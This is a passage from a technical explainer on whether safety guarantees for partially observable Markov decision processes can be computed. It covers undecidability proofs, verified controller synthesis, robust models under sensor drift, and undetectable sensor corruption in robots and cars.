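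The question is also easy when the policy can observe the true state. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) points out that an algorithm can then answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The algorithm only has to find one number for each state, the best probability of staying safe from there, and the best policy needs no memory. Under partial observability, the best probability depends on the belief, and even a tiny model can have infinitely many beliefs.

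### Infinitely many beliefs from two states

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves undecidability by adapting a result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word letter by letter. Each letter has its own table of probabilities for moving between states. Some states are accepting, and a word's acceptance probability is the probability that the automaton is in one of them after the last letter.

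An automaton with two states, A and B, is enough to show the difficulty. B is the accepting state, and p is the probability that the automaton is in B. The letter 0 moves the automaton from B to A with probability one half, and the letter 1 moves it from A to B with probability one half. Otherwise it stays where it is. The letter 0 therefore changes p to p/2, and the letter 1 changes it to (1 + p)/2.

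If the automaton starts in A, p starts at 0, and the word 101 takes it to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, and in general the final value of p is the word written backwards as a binary fraction. Words of the same length all produce different values, so ten-letter words alone produce 1,024 beliefs. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, finds this automaton in a 1963 paper by Michael Rabin, who credited it to E. F. Moore.

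A robot with no sensor and two actions that work like these letters would have the same beliefs. It knows which actions it has taken, so it can compute p exactly, and p encodes the whole sequence. Rounding p to a few digits would erase the earliest actions, because they affect only the last digits.

### An undecidable question about words

No algorithm can decide in general whether one of these automata accepts some word with probability above a given threshold. Rote presents three proofs of this. The oldest, by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969, starts from a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem.

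The puzzle gives a list of pairs of words, such as (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11). A solution is a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, in which the first words joined together equal the second words joined together. Here the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 works, since both joined words are 101110011. No algorithm can tell for every list whether a solution exists. The pairs can encode the steps of any computer program so that a solution exists exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

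The proof turns each list of pairs into an automaton whose letters are the numbers of the pairs:

1. One part of the automaton handles the first words. On letter i, it changes p as if the two-state automaton had read the first word of pair i backwards. After a sequence of letters, its acceptance probability φ is a binary fraction that spells out the joined first words.
2. Another part does the same for the second words and has acceptance probability ψ. Adding a 1 after every digit in the list ensures that no difference hides in zeros at the end, so φ = ψ exactly when the two joined words are equal. Both parts join the words in reverse order, which doesn't affect whether a solution exists.
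3. The full automaton picks one of three tests at random. With probability one half, it runs both parts independently and accepts if both accept. With probability one quarter, it runs two copies of the first part and accepts unless both accept. Otherwise it does the same with two copies of the second part.

The overall acceptance probability is

½φψ + ¼(1 − φ²) + ¼(1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼(φ − ψ)².

This probability equals ½ if the sequence solves the puzzle and is lower if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell whether any word's probability reaches ½ would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem. To replace "reaches" with "exceeds", the proof halves these probabilities and adds an amount too small to lift a failed attempt above ¼. The resulting automaton has 15 states.

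If the joined words agree in their first 19 digits, the acceptance probability falls short of ½ by less than one part in a trillion. The first difference between the words may come arbitrarily late, so no fixed precision is enough for every list.

The question is undecidable even for small models. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs an automaton with seven states and fixed transition probabilities for which the question is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. For a robot, the machine and its surroundings would be the same in every case, and only the initial belief would differ.

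### From words to blind plans

A POMDP is blind if it gives the same observation in every state, like the corridor without a sensor. The robot's observations then can't change its plan, so a policy that makes no random choices is a fixed sequence of actions. If we treat the actions as letters of an automaton's alphabet, this sequence is a word.

For tasks with a goal, the reduction needs one more action, "stop", which takes the system to the goal from an accepting state and to a dead end from any other state. A plan that spells a word and then stops succeeds with the same probability that the word is accepted. An algorithm that could decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above λ could therefore also decide whether some word is accepted with probability above λ, which is undecidable. Blind POMDPs are a special case of POMDPs, so no algorithm can decide for POMDPs in general whether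 a safe enough plan exists.

Avoiding unsafe states requires a further step. If "stop" leads to a safe state from an accepting state and to an unsafe one otherwise, a plan can stay safe by never stopping. Madani and colleagues prove undecidability for avoidance too, and a lottery is one way to close the loophole. At each letter, let the run end with probability one half in a lottery that is safe with probability λ and unsafe otherwise. A plan that stops after n letters escapes the lottery with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If its word has acceptance probability p, it is safe with probability

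(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)λ + 2⁻ⁿp = λ + 2⁻ⁿ(p − λ).

A plan that never stops is safe with probability exactly λ. Therefore, a plan with a safety probability above λ exists if and only if some word has an acceptance probability above λ. For example, if λ = 0.25, a three-letter word with acceptance probability 0.26 gives a plan that is safe with probability 0.25125.

This argument applies when the plan must be safe with probability more than λ. When the requirement is at least λ, a similar construction makes the plan write out the steps of a computation that never halts. Random checks lower the probability of safety if the plan misstates any step, so a plan can reach λ only if every step is correct and the computation really never halts.

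### Why probability 1 is easier

Whether an algorithm exists depends on the probability required. The results collected by Chatterjee and colleagues are as follows.

| Required probability | Avoiding unsafe states forever | Reaching a goal eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Anything above 0 | EXPTIME-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| A threshold between 0 and 1 | Undecidable | Undecidable |
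| A threshold, with the state fully observed | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

EXPTIME-complete problems can be solved in exponential time, but every algorithm for them takes exponential time on some inputs. NLOGSPACE-complete problems are much easier. To check whether a goal can be reached with positive probability, an algorithm only has to find a path to it through the graph of possible moves, because a robot that chooses its actions at random will follow that path with some positive probability.

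Almost-sure safety is decidable because it depends only on the belief support. If an unsafe state is possible after some finite number of steps, the probability of permanent safety is below 1, however unlikely that state is. In the two-state automaton, p takes infinitely many values, but the belief support is only ever {A} or {A, B}.

An algorithm can therefore start with a list of all belief supports that contain no unsafe state. It removes a support if every available action could lead, after some observation, to a support that is not on the list. It repeats this until nothing changes. Each remaining support has an action that keeps the next support on the list, and taking those actions avoids unsafe states with probability 1.

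In the corridor without a sensor, suppose cell 1 is unsafe and the robot starts somewhere in cells 2 to 10. A step left might take it into cell 1, but a step right cannot, so if it keeps stepping right, it is almost surely safe even though it doesn't know where it started.

The list grows quickly, from 1,023 possible supports for ten cells to more than a quadrillion for fifty. Software can often represent such lists compactly, but the result in the table rules out a method that is always fast.

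*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) notes another advantage of such questions. Errors in the transition probabilities do not affect the answer, as long as the model has the right list of possible transitions. If engineers estimate that a wheel slips 10% of the time and the true figure is 15%, an almost-sure guarantee still holds. It may not hold if they left slipping out of the model.

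Almost-sure safety is very demanding because it depends on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. A detector that misses one obstacle in a million is no better for this purpose than one that misses one in five, because neither can remove the obstacle from the belief support. Designers who build shields on almost-sure safety get a decidable problem, but they can't benefit from strong evidence that falls short of certainty.

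Some decidable questions in the table cannot be answered from belief supports alone. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with three safe states that look alike. From state 0, the system may go to state 2, where it remains safe forever, or to state 1, from which it can reach an unsafe state. As long as it has not reached an unsafe state, the support is {1, 2}. The system has a positive probability of permanent safety because it may already be in state 2. But if we track only supports, we would wrongly conclude that failure is certain, because it remains possible at every step.

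The last row of the table applies only when the number of states is finite. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, as the stop-sign car does. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach a given set of states, even when the controller observes everything. A single real number can store unlimited text in its digits, much as p does, so a hybrid system can simulate any computer. The stop-sign car still has a safety proof because its dynamics are simple enough for us to find an invariant.

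### Which answers a search can confirm

Let v be the highest probability of staying safe forever that any policy achieves. An algorithm can calculate the best probability of staying safe for one step, two steps and so on, because there are only finitely many ways to act over a finite horizon. These probabilities never rise as the horizon grows, and they approach v.

If v is below the threshold, one of these numbers eventually falls below it too, which proves that no policy is safe enough. For example, if every action carries at least a 1% risk of failure, the probability of staying safe for n steps is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below 90% from the eleventh step on. Searching eleven steps ahead therefore rules out a 90% guarantee for every policy, including those with unlimited memory.

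Checking a finite horizon cannot show that a safe enough policy exists, since a policy that is safe for a thousand steps may fail on the next one. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) states that if some policy is safe with probability above λ, then so is some finite-state controller, a policy with a finite number of memory settings. Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain, and an algorithm can calculate its probability of permanent safety in polynomial time. An algorithm that checks all controllers in order of size will therefore find one above λ, if any exists.

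A run that stays safe forever must eventually have almost no remaining risk. In a finite POMDP, any risk that no policy can eliminate is at least some fixed minimum over a bounded number of steps. Once the remaining risk from certain states falls below that minimum, a policy based on the belief support can eliminate it for those states. A controller can therefore imitate the original policy for a long but finite time and then switch to the support-based policy, with as little loss as desired.

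Running the two searches side by side gives an answer whenever v differs from λ. If v equals λ, neither search halts. The correct answer to "at least λ?" is then yes, but the algorithm can never rule out that a longer run would produce a no. No algorithm can compute in advance how long to wait before declaring a tie, because that would make the problem decidable.

For pure avoidance, the theorem is therefore less damaging in practice than it sounds. Engineers seldom care whether the best achievable safety is exactly 99% or slightly more. If they allow a tolerance, the two searches will always bracket v closely enough to give an answer, although they may take an enormous amount of time.

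The same workaround is not available for tasks with a goal. A different undecidability proof, by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, produces a wide gap between the two cases. As Rote explains, the automaton reads a purported record of a computation and tries to check that each stored number follows correctly from the one before. The numbers are written as blocks of repeated letters, which can be too long for a finite memory to count, so the automaton compares them by flipping coins.

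To compare i copies of the letter a with j copies of b, it runs a contest between "different" and "same". "Different" has two coins, one flipped twice for each a and the other flipped twice for each b. "Same" also has two coins, each flipped once for every letter. A side scores when at least one of its coins comes up heads every time. If i equals j, all four coins have the same number of flips and the contest is fair. If not, one of the coins for "different" has the fewest flips and is the most likely to come up heads every time, which gives "different" the advantage.

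The automaton also compares the remainders when i and j are divided by 12, so an undetected difference must be at least 12. In that case "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely to win as "same". The automaton repeats these contests over many copies of the record and accepts if a unanimous "same" verdict comes before the tenth unanimous "different" verdict.

If the computation halts, a word with enough copies of its true record is accepted with probability above 0.99. If it doesn't halt, no word is accepted with probability above 0.01. Combined with the blind reduction, this means no algorithm can reliably distinguish a task that some plan completes 99% of the time from one that every plan fails 99% of the time. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) give the construction in detail in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*.

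Madani and colleagues said in 1999 that their results extended to approximation, and Chatterjee and colleagues later repeated this claim for maximal probabilities in general. The gap supports the claim for reaching a goal, but not for permanent avoidance, where the two searches can approximate v. But a useful vehicle has to reach a destination as well as avoid collisions, and requiring both with a given probability includes the harder problem of reaching a goal.

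### Finite horizons, discounts and limited memory

The simplest way to make the problem decidable is to require safety only for a fixed number of steps. For example, a drone that makes ten decisions a second on a 20-minute flight needs a guarantee for only 12,000 steps.

The difficulty is then the number of policies. With two actions and two possible observations, a policy for five steps has 31 decision points, so there are about two billion possible policies. For ten steps, the number of policies has 308 digits. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but the problem remains intractable in the worst case.

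A plan checked over a short horizon can also appear safe when a violation is already unavoidable. If the stop-sign car is 30 metres from the sign at 20 metres per second, checking only the next second of its plan reveals no violation, although the car can no longer stop in time. A finite-horizon guarantee is useful if the horizon covers the whole mission, or if the plan ends in a state from which the system can stay safe.

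Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step t counts for 0.99ᵗ of its immediate value. Madani and colleagues proved that comparing the best total with an exact threshold is still undecidable, but the best total can be approximated because distant rewards contribute so little. If each reward is at most 1, everything after the first thousand steps adds less than 0.005 to a total that can reach 100.

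But at the same discount factor, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. A policy can therefore score well by delaying a collision rather than preventing it, so a bound on the discounted total does not bound the probability of ever colliding.

Engineers can also limit the policy's memory, since any real controller has a finite amount. But Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the threshold problem remains undecidable if the memory only has to be finite, because every word in the proof is finite and a controller with enough memory can produce it.

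Limiting a plan's memory to a specific amount helps. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem of reaching a goal with and without such a limit. With a constant amount of memory, the almost-sure problem is NP-complete, which means that an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly but may need a long time to find one. The threshold problem becomes equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is decidable but hard.

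Asadi and colleagues also consider whether policies can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired, even if none reaches it. In their example, a blind agent can wait or commit. Each time it waits, it may move without noticing from a first state, where committing fails, to a second, where committing succeeds. Waiting longer always improves the odds but never makes success certain. It is undecidable whether policies in general can get arbitrarily close to certainty in a given POMDP, but the problem is NP-complete for policies with a constant amount of memory.

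A negative answer under a memory limit rules out only controllers of the chosen size, so a slightly larger controller might still succeed.

### Verified synthesis in practice

Some recent tools search for a good controller that they can verify, instead of deciding every case. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues combines three programs. A planner called DESPOT samples possible futures and suggests an action for a given history. A learning algorithm generalises from these suggestions to a finite-state controller. Storm, a program that analyses probabilistic models, calculates whether the controller meets the threshold. If the controller falls short, Storm returns examples of failure, and the learning algorithm uses them to find and correct a point where the controller departs from DESPOT's suggestions.

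The guarantee depends only on Storm's calculation, so bad suggestions from DESPOT can waste time or prevent the method from finding a solution, but they can't cause it to certify an unsafe controller. The method is certain to finish if DESPOT's suggestions amount to a policy that is safe enough and needs only finite memory, but no one can promise either in advance.

In a small example from the paper, a robot moves on a grid of twelve cells. It sees only which of three colours its cell has, and each move has a 0.1 probability of failing, which leaves the robot in place. Some cells are unsafe, and so is leaving the grid. A controller with four memory settings moves the robot right three times and then back and forth forever between a grey cell and the blue cell above it. The robot stays safe if all three moves to the right succeed, which has probability 0.9³, or 72.9%.

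That controller would satisfy a threshold of 70%. Finding it by brute force would be slow, because there are about 280 trillion ways to fill in a controller with four memory settings, three colours and four directions. If engineers found no controller above 80%, they would still need an upper bound, such as one from a finite horizon, to prove that none exists.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that their prototype solved threshold problems that are still hard for existing formal tools. They recommend it as one method among several, because no single method can succeed on every POMDP.

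*Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) describes a method that explores part of the infinite set of beliefs and, where it stops exploring, substitutes the value of a known policy. This gives reliable lower bounds on the best expected reward and on the probability of reaching a goal. The implementation handled POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, and most of the bounds were within 10% of the best value.

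Models of that size can describe a warehouse grid or a simple protocol, but not a street seen through a camera. The accuracy is also better suited to planning than to certification. If the true best probability is 99.9%, a lower bound that is 10% too low guarantees only about 90%, which allows about a hundred times as many failures.

All these methods also take the observation model as given, so they offer no protection against faults missing from it. In the grid example, a smudge on the camera could make the blue cell look grey. The controller would then move up instead of down and leave the grid, even though Storm's calculation was correct.

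## What happens when the assumptions fail in ways nobody modelled?

The grid robot's guarantee fails when its camera is smudged because the observation model doesn't include smudges. Engineers can add the faults they think of, but any others stay out of the model. Adding a sensor's faults can also turn a problem that an algorithm can always solve into one that no algorithm can solve in every case.

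### From a solvable problem to an undecidable one

When the controller observes the true state of a finite MDP, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy is safe with at least a given probability. Now suppose that the sensor measures the state correctly, but a channel may change the reading before it reaches the controller. The probability of each delivered reading is fixed and depends only on the true state.

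Every finite POMDP can be described as an MDP whose state is read through a channel. The MDP has the POMDP's states, actions and transition probabilities, and the channel delivers each reading with the probability that the POMDP's observation model gives it in that state. The controller receives the same readings under both descriptions, so every policy is equally safe in both. An algorithm that decided threshold safety for every MDP and every channel would therefore decide it for every POMDP, which the reduction from Post's correspondence problem rules out.

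A position sensor stuck on "cell 1" gives the same reading in every state, which makes the system a blind POMDP. The undecidability proof already covers blind POMDPs, so no algorithm can handle even this simple fault in every finite MDP. Knowing about the fault doesn't help the engineers, because the theorem already assumes that they know all of the channel's probabilities.

The result is about the class of MDPs and channels as a whole, and many individual cases are still easy. For example, a channel that always swaps "cell 3" and "cell 7" does no harm, because the controller can swap them back. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general exception, revealing POMDPs, in which every state has some chance, however small, of producing a reading that no other state can produce. Earlier work showed that threshold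 questions about reaching a goal are decidable for these POMDPs. But the exception no longer applies if an attacker can forge any reading, because no reading then identifies a state for certain.

### Three ways to lack a guarantee

Engineers may fail to get a safety guarantee because no algorithm has settled whether one is possible, because none is possible, or because their analysis left out what later goes wrong. People often confuse these situations, although each calls for a different response.

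The ten-cell corridor gives an example of a negative answer. Suppose both end cells are unsafe, and the robot has no sensor, must take a step every turn, and is equally likely to start in any of cells 2 to 9. A first step left is fatal from cell 2, and a first step right is fatal from cell 9. Either way, the robot fails from one of its eight possible starting cells, so no policy is safe with probability above 7/8, or 87.5%. Stepping left and right in turn achieves this limit. Better planning therefore can't meet a 90% requirement, but adding a working position sensor or letting the robot stand still would make it achievable.

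Undecidability is different because it never applies to a single corridor or street. Each individual question has a correct answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gets it right, though nobody may know which. In practice, engineers see a search that has run for a week without a result. They can accept a small tolerance, simplify the model, or look for a proof that works for this case.

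If somebody leaves a bucket in cell 5 and the robot hits it, the 87.5% figure is still correct for the model. But the model has no bucket, so nobody checked whether the robot could avoid one. More computing time on the same model would not have helped. The Airbus A330's sudden dive was this type of failure because the engineers' analysis had left out the pattern of spikes that caused it. The remedy is to add what was missing to the analysis and redesign the system to cope with it.

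### A stuck sensor and Bayes' rule

If the model includes a fault, the controller can infer it from the readings, though perhaps slowly. Suppose an obstacle blocks the way 1% of the time, independently at each reading. A healthy sensor is never wrong, so it reads "clear" 99% of the time, while a stuck sensor always reads "clear". Before the first reading, the probability that the sensor is stuck is 1 in 10,000.

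By Bayes' rule, each "clear" multiplies the odds of a fault by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, which is 1/0.99. After 100 "clear" readings in a row, the odds have grown by a factor of

(1/0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.73,

from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 3,660. The growth is small because the run is unremarkable, since a healthy sensor produces 100 "clear" readings in a row about 37% of the time. It takes 917 of them before a fault is more likely than not. A single "blocked", on the other hand, proves that the sensor isn't stuck.

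Even these figures depend on successive readings being independent. On an empty road, a healthy sensor may report "clear" thousands of times in a row. If the model allows for such runs, each further "clear" is less surprising from a healthy sensor and so is weaker evidence of a fault.

If the designers never listed the fault, its prior probability is zero, and it stays zero because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the readings. A healthy sensor would produce 1,000 "clear" readings in a row about once in 23,000 attempts, yet after seeing them the software still assigns zero probability to a fault. With the fault in the model, the calculated chance of an obstacle behind the hundredth "clear" is about 2.7 in a million. Without it, the calculated chance is zero, even though the actual chance is 1 in 100 if the sensor is stuck.

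Designers might try to solve this by reserving some probability for "any other fault", but to apply Bayes' rule they must also specify how often such a fault would produce a "clear" reading. If they assume it always would, they have described the stuck sensor again. If they assume it would 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of "clear" readings will change the odds.

### Events with no reliable probability

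Sometimes engineers can name an event but can't say how likely it is. *A Flexible Approach to Modeling Unpredictable Events in MDPs* (Witwicki, Melo and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a fire in the coffee room of a research institute in Lisbon. A robot patrols the floor, assists visitors, and goes to the coffee room if cameras detect a fire. Fires are so rare that any single probability would be arbitrary.

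One option is to model the causes of a fire, such as faulty wiring, humidity, and whether the coffee machine is on. This makes the model much larger, and if the robot can't observe the causes, the model becomes a POMDP. Witwicki and colleagues instead leave the causes out and give the fire a range of probabilities, which may depend on what the robot has observed so far. They prove that the observed history predicts the event as well as the larger model does, under four conditions:

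- The state divides into hidden causes, the events themselves, and everything else.
- The robot directly observes the events and everything else.
- The hidden causes develop on their own, whatever the robot does.
- The hidden causes affect everything else only through the events.

The full history grows without limit, so a practical version uses only the last few steps. In simulations, the robot was told only that the chance of a fire was between 0 and 0.7. The best-case and worst-case policies calculated from this range performed about as well as ordinary MDP policies that assumed probabilities of 0 and 0.7. This was no longer true when only a few fires broke out at random times, and Witwicki and colleagues suggest that a simple MDP may not describe such cases adequately. They call the experiment preliminary, but the mismatch is a weakness in a method intended for rare events.

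The method doesn't require an exact probability, but someone must still have anticipated fire, and the cameras must detect it. If a camera is stuck reporting "no fire", the detection requirement fails and the theorem no longer applies.

### Lists of possible models

Engineers who are unsure of more than one probability can write several complete models and look for a policy that works in all of them. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies this problem for a finite list of MDPs. The robot sees its state but doesn't know which MDP on the list describes how it moves.

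*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between winning with probability 1 and only getting arbitrarily close to it, using a pack of 52 cards from which one is missing. At each turn, a player either looks at the top card and reshuffles, or names the missing card and ends the game. A player who waits until all 51 remaining cards have appeared wins with probability 1. If the pack instead contains an extra copy of one card, the player can only count how often each card appears and name the most frequent. Enough draws bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired, but never to 1.

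No algorithm can decide in general whether policies for a POMDP can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that decides this for a list of MDPs, and it runs in polynomial time if the number of models is fixed. They also show how to approximate the best probability that a policy can guarantee across the list, although that algorithm may need an enormous amount of memory. The problem is easier for a list of MDPs because the player always sees the state and the environment never changes, so the player only has to learn which model applies. The card player can also learn safely, whereas a robot that has to find out which floor is slippery may fall while doing so.

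Sensor faults don't fit this framework directly, because it assumes the robot sees its state. Bovy and colleagues study a list of MDPs that differ only in their labels. Within each model, every state has a unique label, but the robot doesn't know which labelling is in use. The goal is to maximise total reward over a fixed number of steps. For a single MDP, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. With a list of labellings, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and most researchers doubt one exists.

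The proof uses a puzzle in which a policy has to set the variables of a logical formula without knowing which of its clauses will be checked. In a single MDP, the policy could identify the clause from its label. The proof therefore adds models in which the labels rotate, so that any label could belong to any clause. A policy that has to succeed in every model can't use the labels to identify the clause, so the problem is again partially observable, even though each sensor on the list is perfect.

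Missing readings can be easier to handle than wrong ones. Bovy and colleagues show that if a sensor returns nothing with the same probability in every state, engineers need only plan for the highest dropout rate on the list. The problem is then in NP. If the rate varies from state to state, the problem is PSPACE-hard again.

In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) consider lists of POMDPs, which they call hidden-model POMDPs. Finding the best policy is undecidable even for a single POMDP, so they search for a good finite-state controller. Their algorithm finds the listed model in which the current controller performs worst, adjusts the controller to do better there, and repeats. It uses what the models have in common to avoid checking each one separately, and can handle lists of more than 100,000 models.

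In one example, a robot must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It can't see its position, but it can detect whether there is an obstacle in its row. Each controller optimised for a single location hits the obstacle at least once on average for at least one of the other locations. The robust controller's worst result across all three is equivalent to a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle once. The search for a robust controller may miss the best one, but the calculated worst case is a lower bound on the chosen controller's performance in every model included in the search.

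*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures success by the value in the worst listed model. Galesloot and colleagues found that their controllers did better than the alternatives in models that the search had not used. This is useful evidence that the controllers generalise, but the lower bound covers only the listed models, so it doesn't guarantee that a controller will avoid an obstacle in a fourth place.

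### Robust POMDPs and adversarial games

A robust POMDP replaces the list with a possibly infinite set of models. For example, the designers might specify that a detector misses between 10% and 30% of obstacles. A policy's guarantee is then its performance under the worst values in that range.

The guarantee depends on the rules of the game between the robot and nature, which chooses the uncertain probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) identifies two rules that designers have to choose. The first, stickiness, determines when nature must fix those probabilities. A worn detector might have a constant but unknown miss rate, while dirt and glare could change the rate from one moment to the next. The second rule determines whether nature or the robot moves first. Galesloot and colleagues warn that many methods for robust POMDPs let the environment change completely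 at every step, which can make their policies too cautious. In hidden-model POMDPs, nature instead picks a model at the start and must keep it.

In a more general game, the opponent can take its own actions throughout the run. This suits deliberate attacks, because designers only have to specify what the attacker can do, not how likely an attack is. But they still have to decide which actions to include, and the guarantee doesn't cover any they leave out, such as forging a distance reading.

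To get any benefit from a sensor, designers have to assume some limit on how it can fail. If their model allows every possible reading at every moment, an attacker can send the same reading forever, which gives the robot no information. No policy can then guarantee more than the best policy without a sensor. In the corridor with two unsafe ends, a robot with a perfect position sensor can always stay safe, but if an attacker controls every reading, the best guarantee is again 87.5%.

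### How much sensor drift a policy can tolerate

All these methods require engineers to state the uncertainty before they look for a policy. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with an existing policy and an acceptable loss of performance, then calculates how far the sensor's accuracy may drift before the loss becomes too large. This limit, δ, is the largest amount by which every probability in the observation model may change.

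The earlier robot that advances after two "clear" reports shows how this works. Its collision probability was 0.5 × 0.2², or 2%, where 0.5 is the chance of an obstacle and 0.2 is the detector's miss rate. Suppose that 5% is acceptable. If the miss rate rises by δ, the requirement becomes

0.5 × (0.2 + δ)² ≤ 0.05,

which gives δ ≈ 0.116. The robot meets its requirement as long as the detector misses no more than about 31.6% of obstacles.

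Realistic models have many probabilities and no such formula, but Kraske and colleagues can find the limit by bisection because a larger δ never improves the worst case. For the detector, δ values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 fail and 0.0625 passes, so the limit lies between 0.0625 and 0.125. Repeatedly halving this interval finds the limit to any desired accuracy. At each step, the software combines the policy's finite-state controller with the POMDP and calculates the worst performance that the permitted changes can cause.

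Kraske and colleagues consider two kinds of drift. In sticky drift, the sensor's error rates change once and then stay fixed. In non-sticky drift, they may also depend on the history of actions and readings. Because non-sticky drift allows more possible changes, its δ is never larger than the sticky δ, and engineers can use it as a cautious estimate. The non-sticky algorithm also takes only polynomial time, while the sticky one may take exponential time.

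The difference also matters for correlated errors. Suppose glare makes the detector repeat its first mistake, so that it misses an obstacle either in both readings or in neither. Each reading still has a 20% miss rate, so a test of single readings would show no drift. But the collision probability has risen to 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The sticky analysis doesn't cover this fault. In the non-sticky analysis, the fault is a change of 0.8, because after one miss the probability of another has risen from 20% to 100%.

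In the main case study, a rover can take a short route through sand or a longer, safe one. The sand is passable if its grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and the rover's sensors for size and texture are imperfect. A δ of 0.2 means the operators accept a 20% loss of value. In 10,000 simulated runs with the worst permitted sensor errors, the rover took the longer route more often when errors made passable sand look impassable, but it still arrived. When errors made impassable sand look passable, it drove in and got stuck.

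In a simplified version with a permitted loss of 10%, δ was 0.1078 for sticky drift and 0.1006 for non-sticky drift. The values differ because the rover interprets texture according to the size it has measured. If the sand is large and angular, a false "smooth" reading is dangerous after a correct size reading but helpful after a wrong one. A history-dependent error rate can be at its worst in both cases, which a fixed rate can't.

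Tolerance varied widely across three standard test problems. In Tiger, an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. In RockSample, a rover decides which rocks are worth collecting. In Baby, a carer decides when to feed a baby that may cry for reasons other than hunger. The table gives the non-sticky δ.

| Problem | 5% loss allowed | 25% loss allowed | 85% loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
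| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |

In Tiger, a drift of about a third of a percentage point can reduce the policy's value by 5%, so engineers would need to know the sensor's accuracy very precisely. In RockSample, even the worst permitted sensor reduces the value by only about 35%, so δ reaches its maximum of 1 if the operators accept a loss larger than that.

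The method can also compare policies with similar expected performance. In a factory example, one inspection policy is designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and another for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Both accept roughly 1 in 100 faulty parts, but Kraske and colleagues found that the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error. In a medical example, a treatment policy based on a cancer test that misses 20% of early cancers yields 98.53 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. Unlimited drift in the test's accuracy could reduce this by about 48 years, so the remaining years don't depend on the test.

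The non-sticky algorithm handled a RockSample problem with 16,385 states in about half an hour, but the sticky one ran out of memory on some versions of Tiger with fewer than 20 states. Both can analyse infinite runs only with discounting, so engineers who want to bound the probability of a collision have to choose a finite horizon.

Kraske and colleagues also assume that a reading with probability zero in some state keeps probability zero there, however large δ is. They describe such assumptions as common in the literature. For the detector that misses 20% of obstacles, the analysis can treat a fault that leaves it stuck on "clear" as a change of 0.8. But if the designers modelled the detector as perfect, a "clear" in front of an obstacle has probability zero, and no value of δ can raise it. For a robot that advances whenever it reads "clear", the analysis would return δ = 1, the highest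 possible tolerance, even though a stuck detector would make the robot drive into the first obstacle it met.

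## Can a system tell from its own readings that they are corrupted?

On an empty road, a detector stuck on "clear" gives the same readings as a working one, so the software can't detect the fault from those readings. More generally, corruption is undetectable if an uncorrupted system could have produced the same readings, because any check that flags them would also flag the uncorrupted system.

### Two cars with the same readings

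The stop-sign car from earlier was 50 metres from the sign while its sensor reported 55. Imagine a second car with a perfect sensor, travelling at the same speed, that really is 55 metres away. If both cars take the same actions, their sensors report the same distance and speed at every moment.

A monitor that receives only these readings must therefore give the same answer for both cars, so it either raises a false alarm for the second car or misses the fault in the first. Neither more computing power nor a longer record helps, because the two records never differ.

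Extra information can distinguish the two cars. If the engineers know that the car started exactly 200 metres from the sign, a first reading of 205 exposes the error. A map and an independent position sensor would also work. In each case, the added information rules out the second car. But the monitor now relies on one more modelling assumption. If the map puts the sign 5 metres from its true position, the monitor will raise an alarm about a perfect sensor.

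### Static, dynamic and active monitors

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) identifies exactly which corruption is undetectable in linear systems, where the effects of separate causes add up. The paper assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the model, sees the full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. The attacker can add any signal to a chosen set of channels. Some channels carry sensor readings, while others affect the physical process itself, as a leak does. Accidental faults are a special case, such as the constant offset a misaligned sensor can produce.

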